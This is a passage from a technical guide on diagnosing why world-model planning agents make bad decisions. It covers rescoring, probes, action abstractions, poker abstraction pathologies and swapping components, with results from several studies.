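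A world model is therefore good or bad only relative to what the evaluation function uses. Rescoring accounts for this without any weights, because a prediction error changes the cost only if the cost function depends on the mispredicted quantity. But the test can't detect errors in anything the cost function leaves out. If it leaves out the block's angle, wrong predictions of the angle have no effect until someone fixes the cost function, and then they may start causing failures. The auditor should therefore repeat the test after any change to the evaluation function.

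### When the score can't use what the model encodes

A world model can also represent exactly what a task needs while the planner's score barely depends on it. Two studies found this in TwoRoom, a navigation task in which a doorway joins two rooms. Both used LeWorldModel, which turns each image into 192 numbers. The planner's score is the squared distance between the predicted numbers and the goal's numbers.

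*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examines a planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Singh first tested the predictor on recorded clips. Even 75 steps ahead, its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. Singh then encoded real images of many positions and compared the model's distances with the true distances.

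| True distance (units of the arena) | Average distance in the model's features |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units, the distance hardly changes, and eventually it falls. The planner can then lower its cost by moving away from the goal, and in 26 of its 37 failures it ended farther from the goal than it began. A simple linear formula could still recover the position from the features almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

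Singh kept the world model and changed only the cost. When the cost was the distance between recovered positions, success on the far goals rose from 26% to 88%. When the cost came from a small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two images, success reached 98%. The network estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the linear formula, but it gave a higher cost to goals on the other side of the wall, which take longer to reach.

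*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the original cost makes so little use of position. It splits the squared distance into a part that depends on position and a part that doesn't. The position part made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the total. Ending exactly at the goal position therefore lowers a plan's cost by less than 1%, which a small change in the other features can outweigh. Using only the position part as the cost raised success from 1.7% to 90.8%, while using only the other part left it at 1.7%.

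They also scored one fixed set of candidates with several cost functions. The original cost function had a rank correlation of 0.018 with the true remaining path length, so its ranking was almost random. A cost function that Li and colleagues trained on the number of steps between recorded states reached 0.729, but this comparison covers only one training run.

How well a learned cost works depends on its recordings. In a separate test, success was 100% when the recordings included enough trips through the doorway and 0% when they included few. The gains were also smaller on Push-T. For goals 50 steps away, adding a learned cost ranked candidates much better but raised success only from 40.0% to 52.7%.

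These experiments reverse the rescoring test by keeping the predictions and changing the score. An auditor who can run both kinds of test learns more than from either alone.

| Agent's score on real outcomes | Better score on predicted outcomes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| right order | wrong order | the world model is at fault |
| wrong order | right order | the evaluation function is at fault |
| right order | right order | repairing either one corrects the order |
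| wrong order | wrong order | both probably need repair |

The table assumes that the better score works as well on predicted features as on real ones, which isn't always true of a learned score. When Singh trained one on real images and tested it on predictions from the original LeWorldModel weights, its average error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. Switching to real outcomes can then correct the ranking even if the predictions contain the necessary information, because the score wasn't trained on predictions. Training the score on both real and predicted features reduced the two errors to 7.4 and 8.2 steps. This is worth trying before attributing the bad decision to the world model, since it usually takes less compute than retraining it.

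### Information that fades during prediction

Another way to look for lost information is to apply the same probe to observed and predicted states. A probe is a small network trained to read a single fact from a model's internal state. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on a simulated car. The car's world model updates its state with every camera image while driving, but it must predict future states without images when planning.

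They trained the probe to detect an obstacle from observed states, then ran it on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They then ran it on states the model predicted from the same starting points.

| Steps imagined | 0 (observed) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the obstacle probe | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The simplest explanation is that the world model gradually loses information about the obstacle. But the probe was trained only on observed states, so it may just be less accurate on imagined ones. Kwon and colleagues argue that a fixed mismatch between the two kinds of state would cause one drop in accuracy at the first step, not a continuing decline. However, the mismatch could grow as the imagined states drift further from real ones. Kwon and colleagues say the clean test would be a probe trained on imagined states.

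The evaluation function was also faulty, because the planner's original score rated states with an obstacle as better than states without one. The researchers changed the score until it ranked observed states correctly, but the car still avoided no obstacles unless they supplied the obstacle coordinates. This fits the case where both components need repair. The study covers one trained model and three routes, and the obstacles never moved.

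The agent measures uncertainty by comparing five versions of its predictor and treating disagreement as a warning. This didn't reveal the problem, because disagreement detected obstacles with an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Agreement among the predictors isn't enough to clear a world model, since they can all make the same mistake.

### When nobody can execute the candidates

Even a physical robot can often run two or three plans a few times each. For a single decision, running the chosen plan and a successful alternative may be enough.

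If even that is impossible, the auditor can use recordings instead of new runs. They can test the evaluation function on real images alone, as Singh did, by checking whether the cost falls as recorded states get closer to the goal. They can also treat recorded action sequences as plans whose real outcomes are known. The world model predicts the outcomes of several sequences that began in similar states, and the auditor compares the costs of the predicted outcomes with those of the real ones.

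This version of the test probably underestimates the world model's errors. Jia and colleagues found that in RoboCasa, prediction errors tended to grow as a candidate's actions became less like any recorded ones, and a search can easily choose unusual actions. Large errors on recorded plans are therefore strong evidence against the world model, but small errors don't rule it out as the cause of the bad decision.

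In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another test that needs only recordings. They train two probes to guess which action led from one state to the next, one on real transitions and the other on the world model's predictions, and test each on both. If the probe trained on predictions works well on predictions but fails on real transitions, the model represents the effects of actions in a way that doesn't match reality. Testing that probe only on predictions wouldn't show this, because the model receives the action as an input and can leave a trace of it in its output.

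Across three tasks, the first probe's error on real transitions tracked planning success much better than prediction error did. That error doesn't involve any predictions, so it reflects the encoder, which this audit counts as part of the evaluation function. An auditor can learn more about the world model by comparing the two kinds of transitions. Chen and colleagues use these measures to choose between models, but don't show which component caused a particular bad decision.

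### Learned value functions

You can check a distance to the goal against the task's success criterion as soon as a plan ends. A learned value function is harder to check because it estimates future reward, which depends on what the agent does next. For this reason, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) defines a value function for a particular policy.

For an agent that adds up H predicted rewards and a learned value V, the auditor needs three numbers per plan:

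- predicted score = predicted rewards + γ^H × V(predicted state)
- rescored outcome = real rewards + γ^H × V(real state)
- achieved return = real rewards + γ^H × average return when the agent continues from the real state

The rewards in each line are discounted as usual. If the rescored outcomes rank the plans in the same order as the achieved returns but the predicted scores don't, the error is in the world model. If the rescored outcomes rank the plans in the wrong order, the error is in the value function. The third number requires many continuations from each state.

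The auditor also has to decide which policy continues. In this invented example, the value function learned from a clumsy older policy, and the current agent is more skillful.

| State after the plan | Learned value | Average return, older policy | Average return, current agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a narrow bridge | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Start of a long road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The value function is exactly right about the older policy, but it leads the current agent to choose the road and miss the better route. It passes the test when the older policy continues but fails when the current agent does. The second test is the relevant one for explaining the current agent's bad decision. The repair is to retrain the value function on the current agent's behavior.

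Some value functions are trained on predicted states instead of real ones, so they may misjudge a real state because it differs from their training data. Rescoring would then reveal an error that played no part in the original decision. To check for this, the auditor can collect states that the world model predicts accurately and compare the values of the predicted and real versions. If the values still differ, the value function scores states differently depending on whether they are predicted or real, and the rescored outcomes are not reliable evidence that it caused the bad decision.

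## Testing whether the action abstraction excluded the right action

An agent with an accurate world model and a good scoring function still fails if its designer left out the actions it needed. An auditor first checks whether the known solution can be built from the agent's actions. If it can, and each action stands for several smaller ones, the auditor checks whether the agent carries them out as its world model predicts. Finally, the auditor gives the agent more actions and a larger search budget to see whether its decision improves.

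### Can the agent express the known solution?

If the agent plans in elementary actions, the auditor can check the known solution directly against the limits on plan length, the permitted values, and any rules about holding or repeating an action. If the agent's actions are coarser, the auditor has to translate the solution into the closest permitted plan and run it in the simulator.

Suppose a Push-T planner must hold each action for five steps, and the demonstration moves the pusher right for three steps and then up for two. The closest held action is the average of the five, a diagonal move that ends at the same point. But the pusher may hit the block on a different side along the diagonal, so comparing the endpoints isn't enough.

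If the translated plan works, the action abstraction didn't exclude a solution. If it fails, the agent may still have another way to solve the task. A demonstration with 40 actions doesn't prove that 25 are too few, because the demonstrator may have taken a detour. To blame the action abstraction, the auditor needs either an argument that covers every permitted plan or a thorough search in the real simulator that finds no solution. The argument is sometimes easy. For example, if each action can move the pusher at most 1 cm and the goal is 40 cm away, no plan of 25 actions can reach it.

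Testing whether the right action was excluded is harder when the agent has learned its action set. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, an agent that plans on two levels. A neural network compresses a sequence of elementary actions into a macro-action, which is a short list of numbers. The high-level search chooses macro-actions, and a coarse world model predicts the state each one leads to. The first predicted state becomes the subgoal for a low-level planner, which searches for elementary actions that reach it.

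You can't tell by inspection which behaviors a four-number macro-action can express, but you can get evidence by using a different method to choose from the same set of macro-actions. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) trained a small network to replace HWM's high-level search. On Cube, a simulated manipulation task, the network succeeded 73.3% of the time and the search 48.0%, although both chose four-number macro-actions for the same world model. The action set therefore seems to have contained better choices than the search made. The search was restricted to the range of values in the training data, so an auditor would also need to check that the network's choices fell within that range. On Push-T, a version of the network without the four-number limit averaged 48.7%, the same as the search, so the comparison provides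 little evidence about the action set there.

Some learned action sets exclude solutions. *Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees* (Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin, 2023) studies puzzle-solving agents that search only over subgoals from a learned generator. If the generator never produces a state required for the solution, the agent can't solve the puzzle, however long it searches. The generator is fixed before the search starts, so this failure counts as a fault of the action abstraction.

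The repair adds every elementary action to the proposed subgoals. A parameter ε sets how much of the search's probability goes to these elementary actions. If the subgoals never help and the only solution takes N elementary actions, the solution's probability is at most ε^N. With ε = 0.1 and N = 5, that limit is 1 in 100,000. The agent can now represent the solution but may need a very large number of search steps to find it.

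### Does the controller carry out each abstract action?

A plan made of macro-actions works only if the low-level controller reaches the states that the high-level model predicts. To test this, the auditor takes states from a successful demonstration and gives them to the controller in order as subgoals, then repeats the run with the subgoals the agent generated. If the controller succeeds with the demonstration subgoals but fails with the generated ones, the generated subgoals probably caused the failure. If it fails with both, the auditor should check whether the controller is faulty or the subgoals are too far apart.

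Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Mind the Gap* on Hi-LeWM, which adds a high-level planner to LeWorldModel and keeps the original planner, frozen, as the controller. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the original planner alone solved 52.7% of the tasks, but Hi-LeWM solved only 38.7%. When the researchers replaced Hi-LeWM's subgoals with true future states from the recordings, success rose to 73.3%. Because the controller performed well with good subgoals, they concluded that the main fault was in how the agent generated subgoals. The controller still failed about a quarter of the tasks with true subgoals, so it had faults too.

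They then compared the high-level model's predictions with the recorded states, first for the macro-actions in the recordings and then for those that CEM chose.

| Macro-actions | Error at the first subgoal | Error at the second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| From the recordings | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by CEM | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The cost function depends only on the final prediction, and CEM made that prediction very good. But the controller receives the first subgoal, which was much worse than in the recordings. This would probably count as a scoring failure under the known-solution test, since CEM's macro-actions have the lower predicted cost.

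In this case the action set was too wide. Hi-LeWM's macro-actions are lists of 32 numbers, and CEM could choose lists that don't correspond to any real sequence of actions. The high-level model had trained only on macro-actions from real sequences, so its predictions for other lists were unreliable.

The test with true subgoals is ambiguous because closer targets also make the score more reliable. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave nearby expert subgoals to a planner with no macro-actions, success on Metaworld rose from 30% to 76%. An improvement with true subgoals therefore shows that the controller can follow them, but not that the original action set was too narrow.

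Closer targets don't help if they are impossible to reach. Xiang and Liu also tried evenly spaced subgoals on a straight line between the current features and the goal features. With the same controller, the success rate was no higher than 4.7% on any of the four tasks, probably because many points on that line don't correspond to a real scene.

An abstract action can also be too vague for a world model to predict its outcome. Suppose the action records only the net displacement of a robot's hand. A hand that reaches down for a cup and comes back up has almost the same net displacement as one that stays still, so no world model could tell the two apart from the action alone. In HWM's robot arm experiments, plans made with learned macro-actions matched the expert's actions more closely than plans made with net displacement, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.80 (1 is a perfect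 match).

The auditor should also log any subgoals that the agent discards. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź et al., 2021) describes a planner that drops a proposed subgoal if its low-level policy can't reach it within a few steps. On Rubik's Cube and a set of theorem-proving problems, the planner dropped about half of the proposed subgoals. If the right subgoal was among these, the low-level policy caused the failure, but a log of only the remaining subgoals would make it look as if the generator never proposed it.

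### Does a larger set of actions help?

The most direct test is to add actions and see whether the agent makes a better decision. But a larger action set also makes the search harder, so a useful new action may bring no improvement.

Suppose a plan has four steps and the agent can choose from 10 actions at each step. None of the 10,000 possible plans works. The auditor adds 10 actions, which raises the number of plans to 160,000, and one of the new plans works. A search that tries 1,000 random plans has a 0.6% chance of finding it. The agent will almost certainly fail again, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the missing actions didn't matter.

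The search budget therefore has to grow with the set. This example has 16 times as many plans, but 16,000 random tries would still find the working plan less than 10% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 480,000 tries. A planner like CEM doesn't sample uniformly, so the auditor can't calculate the right budget this way and should keep raising it until the results stop changing.

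A larger budget can itself affect the agent's decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) reports that, on maps from commercial games, looking further ahead made decisions worse in more than half of the problems. The auditor should therefore also run the original action set with the larger budget. Another useful run adds the known solution directly to the larger set's candidates, so that the agent doesn't have to find it.

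| What corrects the decision | Reading |
|---|---|
| Larger budget with the original actions | the search was at fault |
| Larger budget and more actions, but not the larger budget alone | the action abstraction was at fault |
| More actions, but only with the known solution among the candidates | the original actions excluded this solution, and the search can't find it in the larger set |
| None of these, and the agent rejects the known solution | there is also a scoring failure |

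HWM's maze results show how large the search problem can be. The experiments compared compact macro-actions with a version in which the high-level planner chose every elementary action in the sequence. That version can express any sequence, but the search must choose many more numbers.

| High-level actions | Medium mazes | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|
| All elementary actions | 52% | 37% |
| Compact macro-actions | 95% | 83% |

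The two versions also need different high-level world models, so search may not explain the whole difference. Rate-matched CEM, which holds each action for five steps, restricted DINO-WM's action set in a similar way.

Restricting the action set can therefore be as informative as enlarging it. Caselli and colleagues encoded action sequences from the training data as macro-actions and made CEM sample small variations on them. For goals 75 steps away, success rose from 15.3% to 32.7%, 14.7 percentage points above the original planner without a hierarchy. For goals 50 steps away, the best result was 64.0%, 11.3 points above the original planner, but this also required the agent to choose all its subgoals at the start and follow them in order, instead of regularly choosing new ones.

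With the other settings held constant, the two changes helped much more together than separately.

| Goals 50 steps away | Regularly chooses new subgoals | Keeps its original subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted macro-actions | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| Familiar macro-actions | 34.7% | 64.0% |

An auditor who tried only the restriction at these settings would have concluded that the macro-actions didn't matter. With the best settings for each version, the restriction alone raised success from 38.7% to 48.7%, still below the original planner's 52.7%. For goals 75 steps away, keeping the original subgoals also lowered the restricted version's best result from 32.7% to 22.0%.

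A set of macro-actions can also be too small. In another experiment, Caselli and colleagues trained versions of Hi-LeWM that could use only 16 or 128 macro-actions. For goals 75 steps away, the best success rate was 20% with 16 macro-actions, 34% with 128, and 20% with no restriction. For goals 50 steps away, both restricted versions did slightly worse than the unrestricted one.

The effect of an action set also depends on the world model. The HWM paper reports that adding a high-level planner to DINO-WM raised its success rate from 17% to 61% on Push-T goals 75 steps away, while a very similar addition to LeWorldModel lowered its success rate from 18.0% to 15.3%. An auditor can't assume that an action set will work for one agent because it worked for another.

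### Coarse actions can hide a faulty score

If changing the actions improves the agent's decisions, that doesn't prove the old actions were at fault, because the new ones may depend less on a bad score. Vesessook and Yang report a case where this is a plausible explanation in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a 2026 workshop paper. They tested planners similar to LeWorldModel on a two-room navigation task with a distant door, where progress towards the goal is deceptive.

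Of several ways of scoring plans in the world model's features, including a learned value, the best reached 26.5% success. When the agent instead chose intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to reach them, success rose to between 78.8% and 92.7%. A control that retrieved the nearest recorded example also did well, so the gain may not require a sophisticated way of choosing waypoints.

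Vesessook and Yang conclude that a planner can fail even when its world model contains usable information. But waypoints give the planner a new kind of action and also mean that the score only has to compare nearby states. In the ordinary two-room task, a better score can be enough, as Singh found. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also reports nearly perfect results for most planners with a learned value function and a 25-step horizon. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could repair the score while keeping the original actions, then change the actions while keeping the original score.

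Measurements by Czechowski and colleagues explain why coarse actions depend less on the score. Their Sokoban agent uses a value function that scores each state by its estimated closeness to the solution. Among similar states that were equally far from the solution, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.43. Moving one step closer raised the score by only 1.34 on average, so the error was often larger than the gain from a step.

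Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and each further step adds another 1.34. The value function would then give a lower value to a state one step closer than to a state that is no closer about 35% of the time. For a state four steps closer, this would happen only about 6% of the time, because the expected gain is four times as large but the errors are the same size.

The agent has to choose among many states, so its real error rates are higher. Czechowski and colleagues compared the best next step with nearby states that were no closer to the solution, and found a 64% chance that at least one of those states had a higher estimate. When they compared those states with a state four steps closer to the solution, the chance fell to 29%.

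They also added noise to the exact distance in a six-dimensional grid and gave the search 500 states to explore. The subgoal planner could move up to four steps at a time.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Single steps | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 98.3% |

The grid experiment favors subgoals because the researchers always included one of the best possible subgoals among the options. A learned generator is less reliable. On small Sokoban boards, about 65% of its subgoals were closer to the solution, 17% were farther away, and another 5% made the puzzle unsolvable.

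When an auditor adds finer actions to a coarse agent, the new actions may include the right one and still make the decision worse, because the agent now has to compare states whose true values differ by less than the evaluation function's error. An evaluation function that was accurate enough for four-step moves may not be accurate enough for single steps, so the auditor should rescore the real outcomes after any change to the actions.

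### When more actions make a strategy worse

In poker, a larger action set can lead to a worse strategy even when the search is perfect. No-limit players can bet almost any number of chips, so programs have traditionally planned in a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. Adding bet sizes brings the simplified game closer to the real one, and developers used to assume that this would produce a better strategy.

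Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this with Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. A computer can solve the game exactly, so a harder search can't confound the results. They measured each strategy's exploitability, meaning how much worse it does than a perfect strategy when the opponent knows the strategy being played and can use every bet in the real game. The table gives the expected loss in thousandths of a chip per hand.

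| Bet sizes in the simplified game | Both players restricted | Only the program restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

When both players could only go all-in, the strategy lost up to 238.0. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised the maximum loss to 373.3. Giving every bet size to the program alone led to a maximum loss of 247.7, slightly worse than in the all-in game.

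A smaller example from the same paper shows why. You choose row A or B, your opponent chooses a column, and the table shows how much you receive.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose you plan as if your opponent could only choose c. If B is your only action, you expect 5, and you get at least 5 whatever the opponent does. If you add A, you will choose it because you expect 8 from it, but an opponent who can choose d will leave you with nothing. Adding A hurts you because you planned without considering d.

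Adding replies for the opponent can also be harmful. The best random mix of rows against all four columns chooses B with probability 8/9 and guarantees 5.33 on average.

| Replies in the plan | Best probability of B | Expected result | Worst result against all four replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | anything from 0.625 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 0.545 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.889 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

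Once the plan includes c, choosing B too often looks bad, so the best mix shifts towards A. But A loses to d, which the plan still leaves out. Adding c therefore makes the expected result more realistic but worsens the actual guarantee.

Waugh and colleagues also proved that giving the player more actions can't increase exploitability if the plan includes every reply the opponent can make. The player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result, and having more strategies to choose from can't make that result worse. The right-hand column of the poker results follows this rule. In large games, however, solving the simplified game with an unrestricted opponent usually takes too much computation.

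The finding doesn't mean that larger sets are usually harmful. Waugh and colleagues note that the team that solved the largest simplified game had almost always won the annual computer poker competitions. But a worse result after adding actions doesn't prove that the original set was adequate. If the agent has an opponent, the auditor should also add the opponent's missing replies. An agent without an opponent can have a similar problem because the optimizer's curse grows with the number of candidates.

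### Moves outside the abstraction

An opponent can also make a move that the agent's simplified game doesn't contain. Early poker programs replaced such a bet with the closest one in their simplified game. Waugh and colleagues describe a 2007 program that chose the closest bet by comparing ratios. Suppose its simplified game contains only bets of 4 and 12 chips. If the opponent bets 6, the program compares 6/4 = 1.5 with 12/6 = 2 and treats the bet as 4, because that ratio is smaller. It then plans as if the pot contained two chips fewer than it does. An opponent who knows the rule can exploit it by betting just under 6.9 chips, the point above which the program treats the bet as 12.

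Later programs chose between the two sizes at random, which makes the switch harder to exploit. Under a rule that Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed in 2013, a bet x between the known sizes A and B counts as A with this probability:

(B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

All three sizes are fractions of the pot. In the example, A = 1, B = 3 and x = 1.5, so the program treats the bet as 4 chips 60% of the time and as 12 chips otherwise.

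Libratus, which beat four leading professionals in 2017, avoided rounding its opponents' bets in the later betting rounds. When an opponent made an unexpected bet, it added the exact bet to a new, smaller game and solved that game before replying. Between days of play, it added bet sizes that its opponents had often used in the first round.

If an agent still rounds the opponent's moves to ones in its simplified game, the auditor needs a log of both the real move and the move that replaced it. The auditor can then add the real move to the simplified game, solve the game again and see whether the agent chooses differently. If it does, the abstraction affected the decision, even though the agent's own best action may have been available all along.

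## Swapping components one at a time and in combination

Adding an opponent's real move to a simplified game is a small component swap. The auditor changes one part of the agent, leaves the rest alone and sees whether the decision changes. The auditor can also swap in a better world model, evaluation function or search. Swapping components takes more work than reading a log, but it can measure how a repair, or several repairs together, would affect the agent's performance.

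### How to run a swap

1. Choose the replacement and test it on its own before putting it into the agent.
2. Select the episodes in advance, and include some that the agent solved. A replacement can break those, and a set made up only of failures would improve on any rerun because some of them were bad luck.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the start states, the goals, the number of candidates, the replanning schedule and the format of the data that components exchange.
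4. Run the original and the changed agent on the same episodes, with several search seeds each.
5. Count the episodes that only the original agent solved and those that only the changed agent solved.
6. Repeat with two or more replacements at once.

Several seeds are necessary because two runs that share a seed soon diverge. CEM draws the same first 300 plans in both, but its later plans depend on which earlier plans scored best. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 300 tasks with three seeds under two different scores, and averaged the three results for each task before comparing the scores.

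The replacement can be perfect, such as a simulator in place of the world model, or it can be a person or a stronger component. A stronger component gives a better idea of what a realistic repair would achieve, but the auditor has to decide what "stronger" means. Singh describes three saved versions of LeWorldModel, of which the least accurate at prediction was the best at planning for distant goals.

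The simulator also needs testing, because it may not restore saved states correctly. The *IMWM* experiments left out Push-T because the physics engine kept old contact information, which made the restored states invalid. A workaround changed the physics so much that the unmodified agent's success rate fell from 94% to 30%. Instead of restoring Push-T states directly, You et al. reset a second simulator and replayed every action the agent had taken so far.

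### Human fixes in an image-captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used people as the replacement components in a system that captions images in three stages. A visual detector lists words that seem to fit the image, a language model writes 500 likely captions from those words without seeing the image, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the image best.

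The researchers paid crowd workers to correct each stage's output on 1,000 images. For the detector, workers added or removed objects and activities. For the language model, they removed captions that were not fluent or made no sense. For the reranker, they chose the best of the top ten captions. The system then continued from the corrected output, and crowd workers rated the final captions in separate tasks.

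| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more. The gain from correcting the language model was low, at 1.5 points, partly because workers could only remove bad captions from the top ten. A better language model might also have written good captions that weren't there, so the figure doesn't capture everything that is wrong with the language model.

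Later stages can suppress an improvement or turn it into a new error. When workers corrected only the activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%, because the language model often couldn't build a sensible sentence from the corrected words. In one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Removing that word made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

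Earlier corrections can also make a later one more useful. Workers found a suitable caption among the original ten for only 80.8% of the images, which limits what better reranking can do alone. With all three corrections, 86.9% of the captions were satisfactory, so the first two must have given the reranker better captions to choose from. Nushi and colleagues report results for each correction alone and for all three together, but not for pairs, so their results don't show which two components depend on each other most.

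The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, about half of it for the language model. The method requires components with clear boundaries and outputs that people can read. People couldn't correct the 75,264 numbers in a DINO-WM prediction by hand, but they could replace DINO-WM's evaluation function by looking at images of real outcomes and picking the one closest to the goal.

### Replacing only the search

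The clearest example of a search swap is rate-matched CEM, a planner that Yin and colleagues built to hold one action for each five-step block. It draws these actions with a standard deviation of 1. The released planner instead draws five independent actions per block, so the block's average has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data.

| Tasks | Episodes | Failures, released planner | Failures, rate-matched CEM | Share of failures due to search, at least |
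|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

The last column follows from a short argument. Take all the planners that use only this world model, its cost function and the permitted budget, and let F_min be the lowest failure rate any of them can reach. No better search could avoid those failures, so the released planner's search error is whatever it adds:

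search error = F_released − F_min

Nobody knows F_min, but it can't be higher than the failure rate of rate-matched CEM, which is one of these planners. Therefore:

search error ≥ F_released − F_rate-matched = 135/1,188 − 61/1,188 = 6.2 percentage points

Dividing this by the released planner's failure rate of 11.4% gives 55%.

A different sample of episodes would give a somewhat different result. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, the one-sided 95% limit on the difference is

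0.0623 − 1.645 × √(0.1136 × 0.8864/1,188 + 0.0513 × 0.9487/1,188) = 0.0438

which is 38.6% of the failure rate, reported as 38%. Both planners faced the same tasks, however, so the auditor can also compare them task by task. Rate-matched CEM alone solved 98 episodes, the released planner alone solved 24, and neither solved 37. Using these pairs raises the limit to 41.6%.

The bound holds whatever the reason for the gain, because it depends only on the new planner failing less often without extra knowledge. The new planner may have found good plans that the old one missed, or avoided bad plans that the world model overrates. In either case, the world model and its cost function didn't force the failure. "Search error" is therefore broader here than in the known-solution test, where a failure caused by an overrated plan counts as a scoring failure. This means the 55% can't be compared with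 the share of search labels in that test.

Without the rule against extra knowledge, the class could include planners that use the simulator. One of them might solve every task, and then every failure would count as a search error. Yin and colleagues also exclude separately trained policies and planners that pick whichever random seed happens to work on each task.

An auditor should also choose the new planner before seeing the results, because picking the best of several planners afterward tends to exaggerate the gain. The researchers later tried the released planner with larger random actions on DDP-WM, an agent that differs from DINO-WM mainly in its predictor. Failures fell from 36 to 14, compared with 18 for rate-matched CEM. Using this result would have raised the bound for that agent from 50% to 61%, but they kept the original figure to avoid that exaggeration. On another world model,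 the same change raised failures from 71 to 99.

The share of failures removed by swapping the planner also depends on when the auditor counts them. On Wall and PointMaze, DINO-WM and DDP-WM together failed 179 of 600 episodes after their first plan with the released planner and 110 with rate-matched CEM, a 39% reduction. After three plans, they failed 33 and 6, an 82% reduction. Replanning can repair a bad first plan, so an auditor investigating one decision should compare results before the agent plans again.

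### Replacing only the world model

*IMWM* replaced the agent's predictor with the real simulator and tested it on 600 episodes of each of two tasks. Success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube. The drop on TwoRoom was 13 episodes and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that prediction errors were lowering the agent's success rate on that task.

The paper attributes most of the remaining failures to the search. In 86 of 87 failures on TwoRoom and 127 of 139 on Cube, the recorded candidates included no successful plan in either planning round. When the candidates did include one, the score nearly always ranked a successful plan first. Success also rose sharply, to 98.2% on TwoRoom and 88.3% on Cube, when CEM started from the actions of a similar demonstration, still using the learned predictor and the original score.

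But the score could still be at fault. CEM scores 9,000 plans per decision, and the analysis covers 300 of them. When those 300 included any successful plans, about 93% to 95% of the 300 succeeded, which suggests that they came from late in the search, after the score had already guided it. A misleading score could have led CEM away from the good plans earlier, so the 300 would include none of them.

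You et al. found evidence for this on TwoRoom. They computed the original score for every position in the arena and found a low-cost area around the goal and others far from it. In every failed episode, the agent got stuck in a region far from the goal.

They replaced the score with the length of the shortest path from the predicted outcome to the goal, measured along a graph that connects 5,000 encoded training images to their nearest neighbors. For goals 25 steps away, this raised the success rate from 91.4% to 99.8% with no change to the search or the predictor.

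On TwoRoom, either a better search or a better score nearly eliminates the failures. The search and the score therefore both pass the but-for test, and calling these failures "search failures" leaves out the other possible repair. The two studies used different methods to select tasks, so their exact percentages aren't comparable.

### Replacing the predictor and the score

You and colleagues also combined the new score with perfect predictions. The table shows success on sets of 100 tasks, with one search seed.

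| Task and distance to the goal | Nothing replaced | Perfect predictions | New score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |

For TwoRoom's distant goals, perfect predictions lower performance by 5 points with the old score and raise it by 6 with the new one. On Cube, they raise it by 7 points with the old score and 24 with the new one. An auditor who swapped only the predictor would have found no fault with it on TwoRoom and underestimated its importance on Cube.

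Perfect predictions can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise solve. In the TwoRoom tasks with goals 25 steps away, the agent with perfect predictions and the old score failed 16 tasks, 11 of which the agent with the learned predictor had solved. In all 11, the agent with perfect predictions stopped beside the doorway. From there, the true cost rises before it falls near the goal, so staying put looks better than moving on. You and colleagues suggest that the learned predictor's errors sometimes made moving on look better, which happened to be right. The result with a perfect replacement is therefore not an upper limit on what a component can contribute while another component is still faulty.

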